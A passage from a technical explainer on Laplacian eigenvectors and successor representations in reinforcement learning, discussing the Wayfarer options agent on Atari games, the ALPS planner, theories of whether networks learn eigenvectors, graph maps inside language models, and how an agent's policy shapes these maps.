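- The main network uses the game's score to learn the value of 28 choices, which are the 18 joystick actions and the ten options.

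A gridworld eigenoption stops at a peak, whereas a Wayfarer option stops with probability 0.2 at every step, wherever the agent is. A Wayfarer option therefore lasts five steps on average, or about a third of a second, since each step covers four frames of the game. For the agent to travel further, the main network has to choose the same option again.

The main network also learns while an option runs. The first step trains it on the option itself, and the later steps train it on the joystick actions the option used. It can therefore copy a useful stretch of behaviour even though the option changes as the representation network keeps learning. In one run of Montezuma's Revenge, the main network strongly favoured options in recently discovered rooms and switched to single actions as the rooms became familiar.

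ALLO's high scores in gridworlds don't show that Wayfarer's outputs are accurate, because Wayfarer trains under different conditions. In the gridworlds, the policy was fixed and random, and the agent usually saw each state hundreds of times. Wayfarer's policy changes constantly. To keep training stable, Lintunen and Machado also compress extreme output values and hold the penalty strength b at 0.5. The proof that ALLO settles on the individual eigenvectors assumes b above 2, although *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* reports that ALLO isn't sensitive to b in practice.

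### Scores with and without options

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games that other researchers had grouped together because progress on them was slow. They used the same settings for every game and trained five agents per game, each for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. The table gives the median across runs of the average score in the last tenth of training. Rainbow and IQN are established agents that don't use options. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains inside it, collecting data from several copies of the game at once.

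| Game | Random play | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 364 | 16,927 | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 5,168 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.5 | 33.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | −41 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.5 | 20.1 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 172 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
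| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −14,734 | −16,085 | −29,924 | −29,730 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 2,111 | 1,867 | 5,859 | 1,870 |
| Surround | −10 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0 | 692 | 0 | 1,625 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, Wayfarer scored twice as much as DreamerV3, and the two agents without options scored nothing. In Private Eye, a detective game with long trips between clues, Wayfarer and DreamerV3 had nearly equal median scores, but Wayfarer had the higher mean (34,418 against 26,287). If anything, the comparison favors Rainbow and IQN, because their published results come from slightly easier versions of the games. But Wayfarer did far worse than all three in Beam Rider, and worse than random play in Skiing.

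Wayfarer differs from Rainbow and IQN in more than its options, so Lintunen and Machado also trained a version without options, with three runs of 100 million frames per game. They scaled each game's scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is the human score. The options helped by every measure, but the size of the benefit depends a lot on the measure. The full agent's median was 2.51 times that of the version without options, the mean of the middle half of its results was 1.44 times as high, and its overall mean was 1.21 times as high.

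Another version used the options only for exploration, as Klissarov and Machado's agent does. It was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore but worse overall. This fits the idea that options both help the agent reach new places and help it work out which choices earned points.

These tests show that options are useful, but not that the eigenvectors are accurate, or even that the options have to come from eigenvectors. The 2017 gridworld experiments included options to random states as a control, but the Wayfarer paper has no such comparison. Ten options that pursued random targets, or random mixtures of the same five outputs, might provide much of the benefit or none of it.

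### Where the options go

Lintunen and Machado let some of the options run without stopping to see where they lead. In Private Eye, the option for the smoothest non-constant output began as random movement. After 6% of training, it travelled for almost two minutes through streets, parks and secret passages to a gun that the detective needs. Reaching the gun takes about 600 correct decisions. An option that followed noise would be very unlikely to find such a long route, so the output probably rises along most of it, much as the smoothest eigenvector of a corridor rises from one end to the other. The researchers chose this example to show what the options can do, so it may not be typical.

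In Pitfall!, the agent discovered three good options in the first fifth of training. One crossed a deadly puddle, another jumped over holes and climbed out whenever it fell underground, and a third travelled underground. Even so, the agent's final score was slightly below zero.

Options also worked in places the agent had never seen. In Montezuma's Revenge, 0.4% of the way through training, the agent had only been in the first room, where one option moved right and went down the ladder. When Lintunen and Machado placed the character in an unfamiliar room, the option again moved right and down a ladder. A second option moved left and used ropes, and both avoided skulls.

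This generalisation is very useful, but it has little to do with a map. The skill network had learned how to behave near ladders and ropes wherever they are, which doesn't require any information about where in the pyramid a particular ladder is.

### Finding the pixels that matter

For a more direct look at the outputs, Lintunen and Machado used an attribution method by Jacob Hilton. It searches for a few image patterns that vary in the screens the agent has seen and that also affect the output. Write Σ for the table of how the pixels vary together, and Γ for the average of the output's gradient multiplied by its own transpose, which measures how sensitive the output is to each change in the image. The method looks for a projection Q, which keeps only a small number of patterns, that makes this loss as small as possible:

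Tr[(I − Q) Σ (I − Q)ᵀ Γ]

The loss measures the variation that Q leaves out, with more weight on variation that would change the output. In the simplest case, where pixels vary independently and each has its own effect on the output, the method ranks each pixel by its variance times the output's squared sensitivity to it. A wall therefore scores zero because it never changes, as does a flickering light if it doesn't affect the output.

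An attribution map highlights the parts of the screen where changes affect the network's output. Unlike a gridworld heatmap, which plots a value for each state, it can't show whether two rooms have different values or where values change steeply.

### The slow cars in Freeway

The clearest finding comes from Freeway, where Lintunen and Machado first trained the representation network on the screens with ALLO alone. The attribution map for the smoothest non-constant output highlighted the two slowest cars. The player can't affect the cars, so an option based on this output would earn rewards whatever actions it took.

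A small calculation suggests that the network's result is correct rather than a training failure. ALLO ranks patterns by roughness, which is half the average squared change per step for a pattern of fixed size. Suppose the chicken has ten positions on its way across the road and moves up, moves down or stays with equal probability. The smoothest non-constant pattern over these positions has roughness (2/3)(1 − cos(π/10)) = 0.033. For a car that takes N steps to cross the screen and then reappears on the other side, the smoothest non-constant pattern has roughness 1 − cos(2π/N).

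| Pattern | Roughness |
| --- | --- |
| Car that crosses in 20 steps | 0.049 |
| Chicken's position | 0.033 |
| Car that crosses in 40 steps | 0.012 |

The slow car therefore comes before the chicken, and the fast car comes after it. Two slow cars can also fill all five of Wayfarer's non-constant outputs, leaving none for the chicken. Each car's position needs two outputs, a sine and a cosine with the same eigenvalue, and patterns that combine the two cars can also be smoother than the chicken's. The same effect may have contributed to the failure in Freeway in the earlier Atari study, whose network also had to keep track of the cars to predict the next screen.

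The finished agent uses an extra task to avoid the problem. The representation network sees two screens a few steps apart and must predict which action the agent took at the first. A car's position helps little with this, so the task favours features that the agent controls. With the extra task, the smoothest non-constant output tracked the chicken's vertical position and did not respond to the cars.

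This change made the output much easier to use as a subgoal, and in the ten-game tests the extra task improved the overall results. But the same game gave two different "smoothest" patterns, and the second is the smoothest only among the features that training encouraged the network to keep. Readers can't tell from a label such as "second eigenvector" alone which kind of pattern it describes.

The Freeway score would not have revealed the difference either, since Wayfarer scores 33.7 and Rainbow, which has no eigenvectors, scores 34.0. Only the attribution map showed that the output was following traffic.

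### Keys, doors and the score display

For Montezuma's Revenge, Lintunen and Machado made attribution maps of three rooms. The maps highlighted keys, doors, skulls, laser gates and parts of the score and inventory display. Lintunen and Machado interpret these as signs of bottlenecks, because a change in one of them often opens up or closes off part of the game.

This makes sense for the key. Once the character has picked it up, it can't put it back, so picking it up is the only link between the states without the key and the states with it. That makes it a bottleneck, just as a doorway is, even though the character's position can be the same before and after. Eigenvectors that describe a game correctly should separate such states, which a map of the character's positions would not distinguish.

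The score display has a similar explanation. It changes when the character takes the key and doesn't change back, so its digits indicate that the key is gone. The network could separate "before" from "after" by reading the digits, without representing the key or the door. The attribution map highlights both the score and these objects, but it can't show which would determine the output if they conflicted. Someone could test this by editing only the score in the image.

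A bigger worry is that the background in each room rarely changes. The method can only highlight pixels that vary, and within a room those mostly belong to the character, key, doors, enemies, gates and display. A network with random weights might therefore produce a similar list. Replacing Γ with the identity matrix would show which pixels vary most, regardless of the output, and comparing that map with the original would show how much the output contributes. The paper doesn't report either comparison.

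These maps also combine all the outputs, so they can't link the key to a particular eigenvector. They support the modest claim that the representation as a whole is sensitive to objects that matter for progress. The Freeway maps are stronger evidence because they compare two networks on the same game, and the difference between the maps matches the difference in training.

### Testing distances by planning with them

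A planner can test much more of the representation than the states where its eigenvectors peak. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* introduces ALPS, an agent that uses eigenvector estimates to measure how far apart two states are. It learns from recorded data and then must reach given goals.

ALPS trains its network with ALLO and divides each output by the square root of its eigenvalue. The squared distance between two states is then roughly proportional to a random walk's round-trip time between them. The agent groups recorded states that are close by this measure into clusters and notes which clusters have transitions between them in the data. To reach a goal, it finds the shortest chain of clusters and heads for the centre of each in turn. To choose actions, it uses a learned model to predict where many short action sequences would lead and picks one that brings it closer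 to the next centre.

Dividing by the eigenvalues makes this a harder test than using plain distances, because rotating the outputs changes the scaled distances but not the plain ones. In the four-cell maze, the round trip from cell 1 to cell 4 takes 48 steps on average, three times as long as the round trip to cell 2. The true second and third eigenvectors alone put cell 4 at 3.9 times the distance of cell 2. With the two rotated mixtures from the graph drawing example, the ratio falls to 1.5, so the measure barely reflects the wall between cells 1 and 4.

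The most direct test used three small mazes. Each observation was an image of a blurred dot that marked the agent's position, with no walls in it, and the data came from a uniform random policy. The comparison was with PcLast, an earlier planner that learns its distances in another way:

| Maze | PcLast, no subgoals | ALPS, no subgoals | PcLast, 16 clusters | ALPS, 16 clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
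| Hallway | 51% | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| Rooms | 30% | 92% | 57% | 96% |
| Spiral | 35% | 91% | 60% | 94% |

Without subgoals, the planner relies only on the distance to the goal. In the spiral, following straight-line distance would send it into a wall, but ALPS still succeeded 91% of the time. The representation must have captured the walls through the agent's movements, because the images didn't show them. This success rate is better evidence about the overall shape of the outputs than a game score, since a planner with badly wrong distances would get stuck.

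The larger tests used simulated robots from a benchmark called OGBench. Some versions gave the agent the robot's exact position, and others gave it images in which the colour of the floor identified the location. Here are some of the success rates, next to the best of six earlier methods for each task:

| Task | Input | Best earlier method | ALPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant robot, giant maze, short recordings | State | 2% | 92% |
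| Ant robot, large maze, very noisy recordings | State | 10% | 90% |
| Ant robot, giant maze, short recordings | Images | 0% | 55% |
| Ant robot, large maze, very noisy recordings | Images | 1% | 26% |
| Ant robot, giant maze, long recordings | Images | 47% | 36% |
| Rolling ball, maze with teleporters, short recordings | State | 44% | 13% |
| Robot arm, two cubes | State | 40% | 2% |

ALPS did best when the recordings were short or noisy and the agent had to join pieces of them into a long route. The clusters were essential. When the planner skipped them and headed straight for the goal, the ant's success rate in a large maze with short recordings fell from 95% to 11%. So the distances were good enough for planning from cluster to cluster, but they couldn't guide the robot all the way across a big maze. The learned model of the robot's movements may also have contributed to the failures,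 because its errors build up over a long plan.

ALPS also plots every recorded state in one of the mazes, coloured by distance from a chosen point in one plot and by cluster in another. The distances follow the corridors, and the clusters do not cross walls. The maze has a known floor plan and the agent receives its position as input, so these plots show that the method can give a readable map, but not that it does so for every task with images.

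The teleporters show how such a map can mislead. A robot that enters one may come out elsewhere in the maze or in an area it can't leave. ALLO treats every connection as if it worked in both directions, so the network places the entrances and exits close together, and in the paper's plot they all fall into one cluster. The planner then sends the robot toward the teleporters when the goal is near one of them, and the robot sometimes ends up trapped. The player can't undo taking a key in Montezuma's Revenge either, so the same assumption distorts distances there, although nobody can measure by how much.

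The problem with cubes is closer to the one with the Freeway cars. ALPS moved a single cube to its target 68% of the time, but almost never succeeded with two. Its representation describes the arrangement of everything at once. If the arm moves one cube the same way in two sequences, but the other cube rests in a different place in each, the network places the sequences far apart, even though the second cube doesn't affect the movement. To fix this, the paper suggests using a separate representation for each object.

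## Whether networks form these eigenvectors without being told to

Wayfarer and ALPS have eigenvector estimates because their designers trained a network with a loss designed to produce them. An ordinary agent is trained without such a loss. The last hidden layer of its value network turns each state into a list of features, and the network outputs a weighted sum of those features. If that layer already contains the eigenvectors, pictures of the eigenvectors show part of what the agent has learned; otherwise, the pictures come from a separate tool that researchers added.

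Temporal-difference learning gives us good reason to expect networks to form these eigenvectors. It repeatedly replaces each state's prediction with a discounted average of the predictions at the next states. This amounts to repeatedly multiplying the predictions by γP, which shrinks rough patterns faster than smooth ones.

### A derivation for a linear network

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, made this argument precise. Let Φ be a table of features, with a row for each state and a column for each hidden unit. The network makes M separate value predictions, Φw₁ to Φw_M, from the same features. There is no reward, so the right answer is zero everywhere. Temporal-difference learning moves each prediction Φw towards γPΦw, and the features change at the rate

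dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ × (1/M) Σ wₘwₘᵀ

If the weights are random and never change, the average of wₘwₘᵀ approaches the identity matrix as M grows. That leaves

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ

Now write the values of one hidden unit as a weighted sum of the eigenvectors of P. The component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ shrinks in proportion to e^(−(1 − γμ)t). The rate 1 − γμ is one divided by the SR's eigenvalue, so the SR's leading eigenvectors fade most slowly. In the two-room building with γ = 0.9, components that all start at 1 shrink like this:

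| Eigenvector | Rate | At t = 5 | At t = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Room against room | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Three eigenvectors with μ = 0 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Most negative eigenvalue | 1.47 | 0.0006 | 0.0000004 |

By t = 5 almost nothing is left except the constant and the contrast between the rooms, although the agent has never received a reward. Lyle and Rowland prove that the space spanned by K units approaches the space spanned by the first K eigenvectors. The proof assumes that:

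- the policy never changes
- rewards are zero (otherwise the result applies to the difference between the features and their final values)
- the network can change one state's features without affecting any other state's, as in a table, and updates all states equally
- the number of predictions is infinite and their weights stay at random values
- the eigenvalues of P are real and all differ in size. (The two-room building breaks this rule, but its tie at zero doesn't affect the first two eigenvectors.)

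Symmetric transitions aren't on the list, because the result is about P and not the graph Laplacian.

The most worrying assumption is that the weights are frozen, because real agents train them. Lyle and Rowland trained the weights too, in a four-room grid with 10 units and 20 predictions. Early in training, the unit they plotted came to resemble a smooth eigenvector, the fifth. By the end it had turned into the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, which isn't smooth at all and doesn't give a tidy map. They leave the reason open.

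The features also shrink towards zero when there is no reward to predict. Lyle and Rowland address this by having the network predict values for many randomly generated reward functions. The features then converge to nonzero values, but in the theory the eigenvectors of P describe how the features approach those values, not the values themselves.

### Eigenvectors in a subspace, not in single units

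Even when every assumption holds, the theorem doesn't say that any hidden unit equals an eigenvector. Suppose unit A starts as the constant plus the room pattern, and unit B as the constant minus the room pattern. At t = 5 they have these values:

| State | Unit A | Unit B | A − B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.78 | −0.35 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.29 | 0.92 | −0.63 |

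The difference between the two units is an exact multiple of the second eigenvector, though neither unit is that eigenvector by itself. With longer training, each unit shows the rooms less clearly, because the constant fades more slowly than the room pattern. At t = 20 the constant is 14 times as large as the room pattern, so a heatmap of either unit would look nearly flat, but the difference between the units still contains the information about the rooms.

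So a researcher has to look for a weighted sum of units that matches the eigenvector. But Wu and colleagues' four-room grid has only 152 states, and a layer with 512 units can easily have enough independent features to reproduce any list of 152 numbers, including random ones. A perfect match would then not show that the network had learned the eigenvector. A fair test uses only the few directions in which the features vary most, and compares the result with the same measurement on an untrained network.

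The subspace a network finds also depends on how it learns. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied features trained to predict the SR. They assume that the weights are always the best ones for the current features, rather than frozen. Under temporal-difference learning, any equilibrium built from eigenvectors other than the leading ones is unstable. Under Monte Carlo learning, which corrects a prediction only once the actual sum of future visits is known, the features tend toward the SR's leading singular vectors, the patterns that best reconstruct the whole table from a few columns. The two subspaces are the same if P is symmetric and all states are weighted equally, but generally differ otherwise. In tests on randomly generated 50-state environments, each learning rule found the subspace the theory predicts for it.

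Sometimes there is no subspace for the features to converge to. Le Lan and colleagues give the example of a loop in which the agent always moves from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. Apart from the constant, its eigenvectors are a complex pair that real-valued features can't separate. A network with two features can represent only the constant and half of the pair, so its features rotate forever. They are equally good for learning values at every point of the rotation.

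### Networks that predict their own features

Many agents also train their features by self-prediction, in which a network learns to predict its own features at the next state. As with graph drawing, giving every state the same features would make the predictions perfect but the features useless. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, identify two conditions that prevent this. The part of the network that makes the prediction must adapt much faster than the features, and training must treat the next state's features as fixed. Under these conditions, the lengths of the features and the angles between them never change, so two different features can't merge into one.

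For a symmetric P, equal weight on all states and features that start at right angles with equal length, Tang and colleagues prove that training never lowers

f = Trace[(ΦᵀPΦ)ᵀ(ΦᵀPΦ)]

If the features are eigenvectors, f is the sum of their squared eigenvalues, so it is largest for the subspace spanned by the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. In the two-room building, the best three features include the pattern with eigenvalue −0.521, which has opposite signs on the two sides of the door and ranks last of the six in the SR. Including it makes sense for a network that predicts one step ahead, because a pattern that flips at every step is easy to predict, but the pattern doesn't resemble the building's layout.

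Training may also stop short of the best subspace. Tang and colleagues' example has two states and an agent that switches between them 90% of the time, which gives eigenvalues of 1 and −0.8. A single feature that starts near the second eigenvector never reaches the first. (The paper describes it as ending at a point that isn't an eigenvector. But f is zero there, and their own theorem says f can't fall, so it must settle on the second eigenvector.)

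When P isn't symmetric, f can go down as well as up. In simulations of random environments, f usually rose a lot but didn't always reach its maximum, and in one three-state environment designed for the purpose, it barely changed. *R2R2* (2026), a method for reusing an agent's past experience, builds on this analysis, starting from the same trace formula.

### Features learned from Atari games

In *Proto-Value Networks*, Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023) applied the idea at a large scale. They chose their network's training tasks with the eigenvectors in mind, but didn't train it on a Laplacian loss. For each of up to 100 sets of game screens, the network predicts how often an agent that plays uniformly at random will see a screen from that set, with later visits discounted as in the SR. An untrained network with random weights determines which screens belong to each set. In an idealised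 version of this training, with complete returns instead of temporal-difference targets, the best features span the leading singular vectors of the table of visits. If that table is symmetric, these vectors are the proto-value functions.

Farebrother and colleagues trained a network on recorded play from 46 games, then froze it and let an agent learn only a weighted sum of its features. With 3.75 million steps of play, the agent was competitive in many games with DQN, a standard agent that had 50 million steps. It also clearly beat an agent that used features from an untrained network of the same size, so the learned features are useful.

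It is much less clear whether they are eigenvectors, and one comparison suggests that the linear theory is missing something important. Farebrother and colleagues replaced the random networks with hash functions, which assign screens to sets almost arbitrarily, so two screens that differ by one pixel can end up in different sets. This should work very well in a small table, because arbitrary sets treat all states alike, much as the SR does, but in Atari it did far worse. The random networks tend to group similar-looking screens, and the good results seem to depend on that. The linear theory can't account for this, because it assumes that the features of one state have no effect on those of another.

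The paper also plots the features over one episode of the game Chopper Command, and consecutive screens lie close together in the plot. Eigenvectors with small Laplacian eigenvalues would produce this pattern, but so would any other features that change slowly during play.

In *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022) examined the 512-unit hidden layers of five agents trained in the ordinary way on 60 Atari games. They measured effective dimension, which is low when the features spread evenly over many states and high when some feature singles out a particular state. Like the theorems above, this measure depends only on the subspace the features span, not on the individual units. Agents with better scores typically had a lower effective dimension.

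That finding is about generalisation and can't show whether a network has formed eigenvectors. A single constant feature has the lowest possible effective dimension. In the same paper, the exact leading singular vectors for a 20-by-20 grid have a higher effective dimension than those for a grid of the same size whose opposite edges are joined. To find out whether an ordinary agent forms eigenvectors, someone would have to train it in an environment small enough to compute the exact eigenvectors for comparison.

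### Graphs inside language models

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can choose the graph. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid, took a random walk over it and gave the resulting sequence to the language model Llama-3.1-8B without further training. For each word, they averaged the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) over the most recent 50 words of the walk. They plotted these averages along the two directions in which they varied most, known as the first two principal components. When the walk was long enough, the plotted words formed the grid.

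The components also match the graph's second and third Laplacian eigenvectors numerically:

| Graph | First component and second eigenvector | Second component and third eigenvector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square grid | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Hexagonal grid | 0.745 | 0.755 |

These are absolute cosine similarities. The second and third eigenvalues are equal for a square grid and a ring, so the plane spanned by their eigenvectors matters more than either eigenvector's similarity.

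Park and colleagues propose that the model does something like minimising the roughness of its activations on the graph. They prove that activations that minimise roughness without collapsing would have exactly these principal components. As the walk got longer, roughness fell, reaching its minimum shortly before the model's next-word predictions improved sharply.

But a simpler process could produce the same picture. Suppose each word's new activation is half its old activation and half the average of its neighbours'. In the two-room building, one round of this mixing keeps 93% of the room pattern, 50% of the patterns with eigenvalue 0 and 24% of the one with the negative eigenvalue. A few rounds would leave mostly the smooth eigenvectors, without any search for a map.

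The graph doesn't always appear in the first components. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the first two components still showed the usual weekly cycle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Someone who plotted only the first two would have concluded that the model had ignored the new order.

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) studied graphs that a network stores in its weights. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to name a neighbour of a given node. A lookup table of links would be enough for this task, but in a graph of many long paths fanning out from one root, the network gave similar internal representations to the first and last nodes of the same path, even though those two nodes never appeared together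 in training.

A much simpler network with a single table of node descriptions shows where this may come from. On small graphs, its descriptions ended up in the space spanned by the second Laplacian eigenvector and a few that follow it. Each description had 100 numbers, far more than the graph had nodes, so the network's size did not force it to use so few dimensions. For Transformers, the link to eigenvectors is only a conjecture. Their maps are messier, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that they mix eigenvectors with a lookup table. On small graphs, a wide network could form the lookup table in two training steps, while the map took about 100. Why training still ends with the map is an open question.

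Some of these networks also learned patterns that place neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. These patterns have negative eigenvalues, like the late features in Lyle and Rowland's grid. The patterns usually vanished when the researchers linked each node to itself.

### Does the network use the map?

A map decoded from a network doesn't necessarily affect what the network does. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "deployable" if it helps cause the model's response and "inert" if researchers can decode it but the model doesn't use it. To tell which it is, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

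Park and colleagues made a first attempt. They took the activation for the last word of the walk and changed only its first two or three principal components, so that they matched those of another word on the graph. If the model uses these components as a position, it should now predict a neighbour of that other word. The table shows how often its top prediction was one:

| Change to the activation | Ring | Square grid | Hexagonal grid |
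| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random direction | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| Two components | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| Three components | 77% | 68% | 42% |

The components clearly influence the prediction, but they don't fully determine it. Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and the causal link incomplete.

The effect may not extend beyond the next word, either. Lepori and colleagues repeated the graph task with four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. The models continued the walk well when it was placed at the start of their own reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message, with a few formatting markers between it and the answer. The map in the activations was just as good in both cases.

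In a second task, the models saw a walk followed by about ten examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. On a 4-by-4 grid they got about 40% right. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't too hard for them. A likely reason for the errors is that the models' activations reflected the grid less faithfully when the words came up again in the examples than during the walk.

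A map stored in the weights seems easier to use. Noroozizadeh and colleagues gave their networks the last node of a path and asked for the first step from the root towards it. Solving this with a lookup table means tracing up to ten links backwards. The networks were up to 100% accurate on paths they had never seen whole. When the researchers froze the node descriptions at their random starting values, so that no map could form there, the networks failed. This is fairly strong evidence that the map matters, although freezing the descriptions also prevents the networks from storing anything else they might have learned there.

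The same kind of test would work on a reinforcement learning agent in a small gridworld. A researcher could shift the hidden layer's activity along the direction that separates two rooms, without changing it in other directions, and see whether the agent chooses actions that suit the other room. High Atari scores can't replace this test, because an agent can play well without using the room pattern, even if its features contain it.

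## Whether the map shows the environment or the policy

A network can contain an accurate map, and even use it, without the map being a floor plan. The transition matrix P already mixes the environment with the agent's behaviour. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s, and p(s′|s, a) is the probability that this action leads to s′, then

P(s, s′) = Σ π(a|s) p(s′|s, a), over all actions a

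The SR depends only on the discount factor and the state-transition matrix P, which combines the policy π with the environment's dynamics p. Two situations with the same P therefore have the same eigenvectors, even if a wall blocks a move in one and the agent never chooses that move in the other.

### A stiff door or a reluctant agent

In the two-room building, an agent following the uniform random policy goes through the door with probability 1/3 when it is at the door, in state 3 or 4. Suppose the agent can also wait, but does so only in these two states, where it now waits with probability 3/10 and goes through the door with probability 1/30. It behaves as before in every other state, and the door still opens every time.

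| | Uniform random policy | Reluctant agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of going through the door from state 3 | 1/3 | 1/30 |
| Second eigenvalue of the SR (γ = 0.9) | 4.32 | 8.39 |
| Second eigenvector, states 1 to 3 | 1, 1, 0.56 | 1, 1, 0.94 |

The reluctant agent has the same eigenvector as an agent that moves at random but faces a stiff door that opens on only one try in ten. The transition matrix P is identical in the two cases, so the heatmap cannot be used to tell them apart.

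The example still works if the agent can't wait and turns back into the room instead. The eigenvalue is then 8.71 and the value at the door is 0.95. The eigenvalue changes much more than the eigenvector. It nearly doubles for the reluctant agent, while the cosine similarity between the old and new eigenvectors is 0.98.

In this building the habit only exaggerates a door that exists. A habit can also put a door where there is none, as the four-cell maze shows. Here is the leading non-constant eigenvector of its SR under four policies, scaled so that cell 1 has the value 1:

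| Policy | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | SR eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform random | 1 | 0.41 | −0.41 | −1 | 4.31 |
| Avoids moving between cells 1 and 2 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.35 | −0.40 | 7.80 |
| Prefers to move towards cell 4 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.07 | −0.06 | 3.38 |
| Goes straight to cell 4 and stays | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent in the second row moves between cells 1 and 2 a tenth as often as the random agent and bumps into a wall instead. A reader who assumed its heatmap came from a random walk would wrongly infer a narrow doorway between the two cells.

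The agent in the third row moves forward with probability 0.4 and back with probability 0.1. It spends 75% of its time in cell 4, and the sign change moves from the middle of the path to the last step. In the last row, the agent has learned its task perfectly, and almost nothing of the map remains because the SR has only two eigenvectors, the constant and a pattern that singles out cell 1. A four-by-four matrix usually has four. An agent that learns its SR while it learns the task would go from something like the first row to something like the last, even though the maze never changes.

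### Walking in one direction

The policies so far at least give real numbers. The one-way loop from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, which kept a network's two features rotating forever, doesn't. Multiplying a list of values by its P replaces each state's value with the next state's, so an eigenvector's values have to change by the same factor μ at every step and return to where they started after three. That requires μ³ = 1, which has three solutions:

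μ = 1 and μ = −0.5 ± 0.866i

where i is the square root of −1. The constant eigenvector belongs to μ = 1. The other two have the form (1, μ, μ²), and with γ = 0.9 their SR eigenvalues are 0.54 ± 0.29i.

A heatmap needs one real number per state. The real parts of (1, μ, μ²) are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which make state 1 stand out. But any nonzero multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector, and multiplying this one by μ changes the real parts to −0.5, −0.5 and 1, so state 3 stands out instead. Fixing the length of a real eigenvector leaves only its sign to choose, but a complex eigenvector of fixed length can still be multiplied by any complex number of magnitude 1, and the resulting heatmaps are all equally correct.

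The usual remedy is to average the agent's movement with the same movement played backwards. Giorgi and colleagues define the Laplacian for an arbitrary policy as

L = I − (P + Φ⁻¹PᵀΦ)/2

Here Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped, and Φ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the stationary distribution φ, the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in each state. The entry of Φ⁻¹PᵀΦ for states i and j is φⱼP(j, i)/φᵢ, the probability that an agent now in state i was in state j one step ago. L uses the average of these backward probabilities and the forward probabilities in P.

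In the loop, the agent spends a third of its time in each state, so Φ cancels out and the backward matrix is simply the walk in the opposite direction. Both directions give

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| State 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| State 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

with eigenvalues 0, 1.5 and 1.5. The eigenvectors are now real, though the tie still leaves the choice of picture open. An agent that picks its direction at random at every step gives the same matrix too.

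Neural approximations make this correction whether or not anyone intends it. The squared differences in the graph drawing objective stay the same if the successive states s and s′ swap places. If the data follow the stationary distribution,

½ E[(f(s) − f(s′))²] = fᵀΦLf

so a network trained this way estimates the eigenvectors of L. When P is symmetric, or more generally when the walk looks statistically the same forwards and backwards, those are also the SR's eigenvectors. For one-way movement they generally aren't, and a paper that calls them SR eigenvectors is then describing a different object.

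The weights in Φ are easy to leave out. Giorgi and colleagues found incorrect general formulas in two earlier papers, including the one by Gomez and colleagues, although the errors don't affect either paper's main results. If you average P and Pᵀ without Φ, the rows may no longer add up to 1. For the agent that prefers to move towards cell 4, the first row adds up to 0.85, so the constant list is no longer an eigenvector.

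Symmetrising loses the direction of transitions. On a one-way ring of 20 states, returning to the previous state takes 19 moves, but L represents the two states as close neighbours. The robot in *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* that kept getting trapped by teleporters had the same problem.

Averaging P with its reverse also doesn't remove the effect of the agent's habits. The reluctant agent's P is already symmetric, so the average is the same matrix, and the map still exaggerates the door. For the agent that goes straight to cell 4 and stays, φ is zero in the other three cells, so Φ⁻¹ doesn't exist. Giorgi and colleagues' theorems, including their bound on value errors, assume that the agent can reach every state from every other under its policy.

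### The same rooms under different policies

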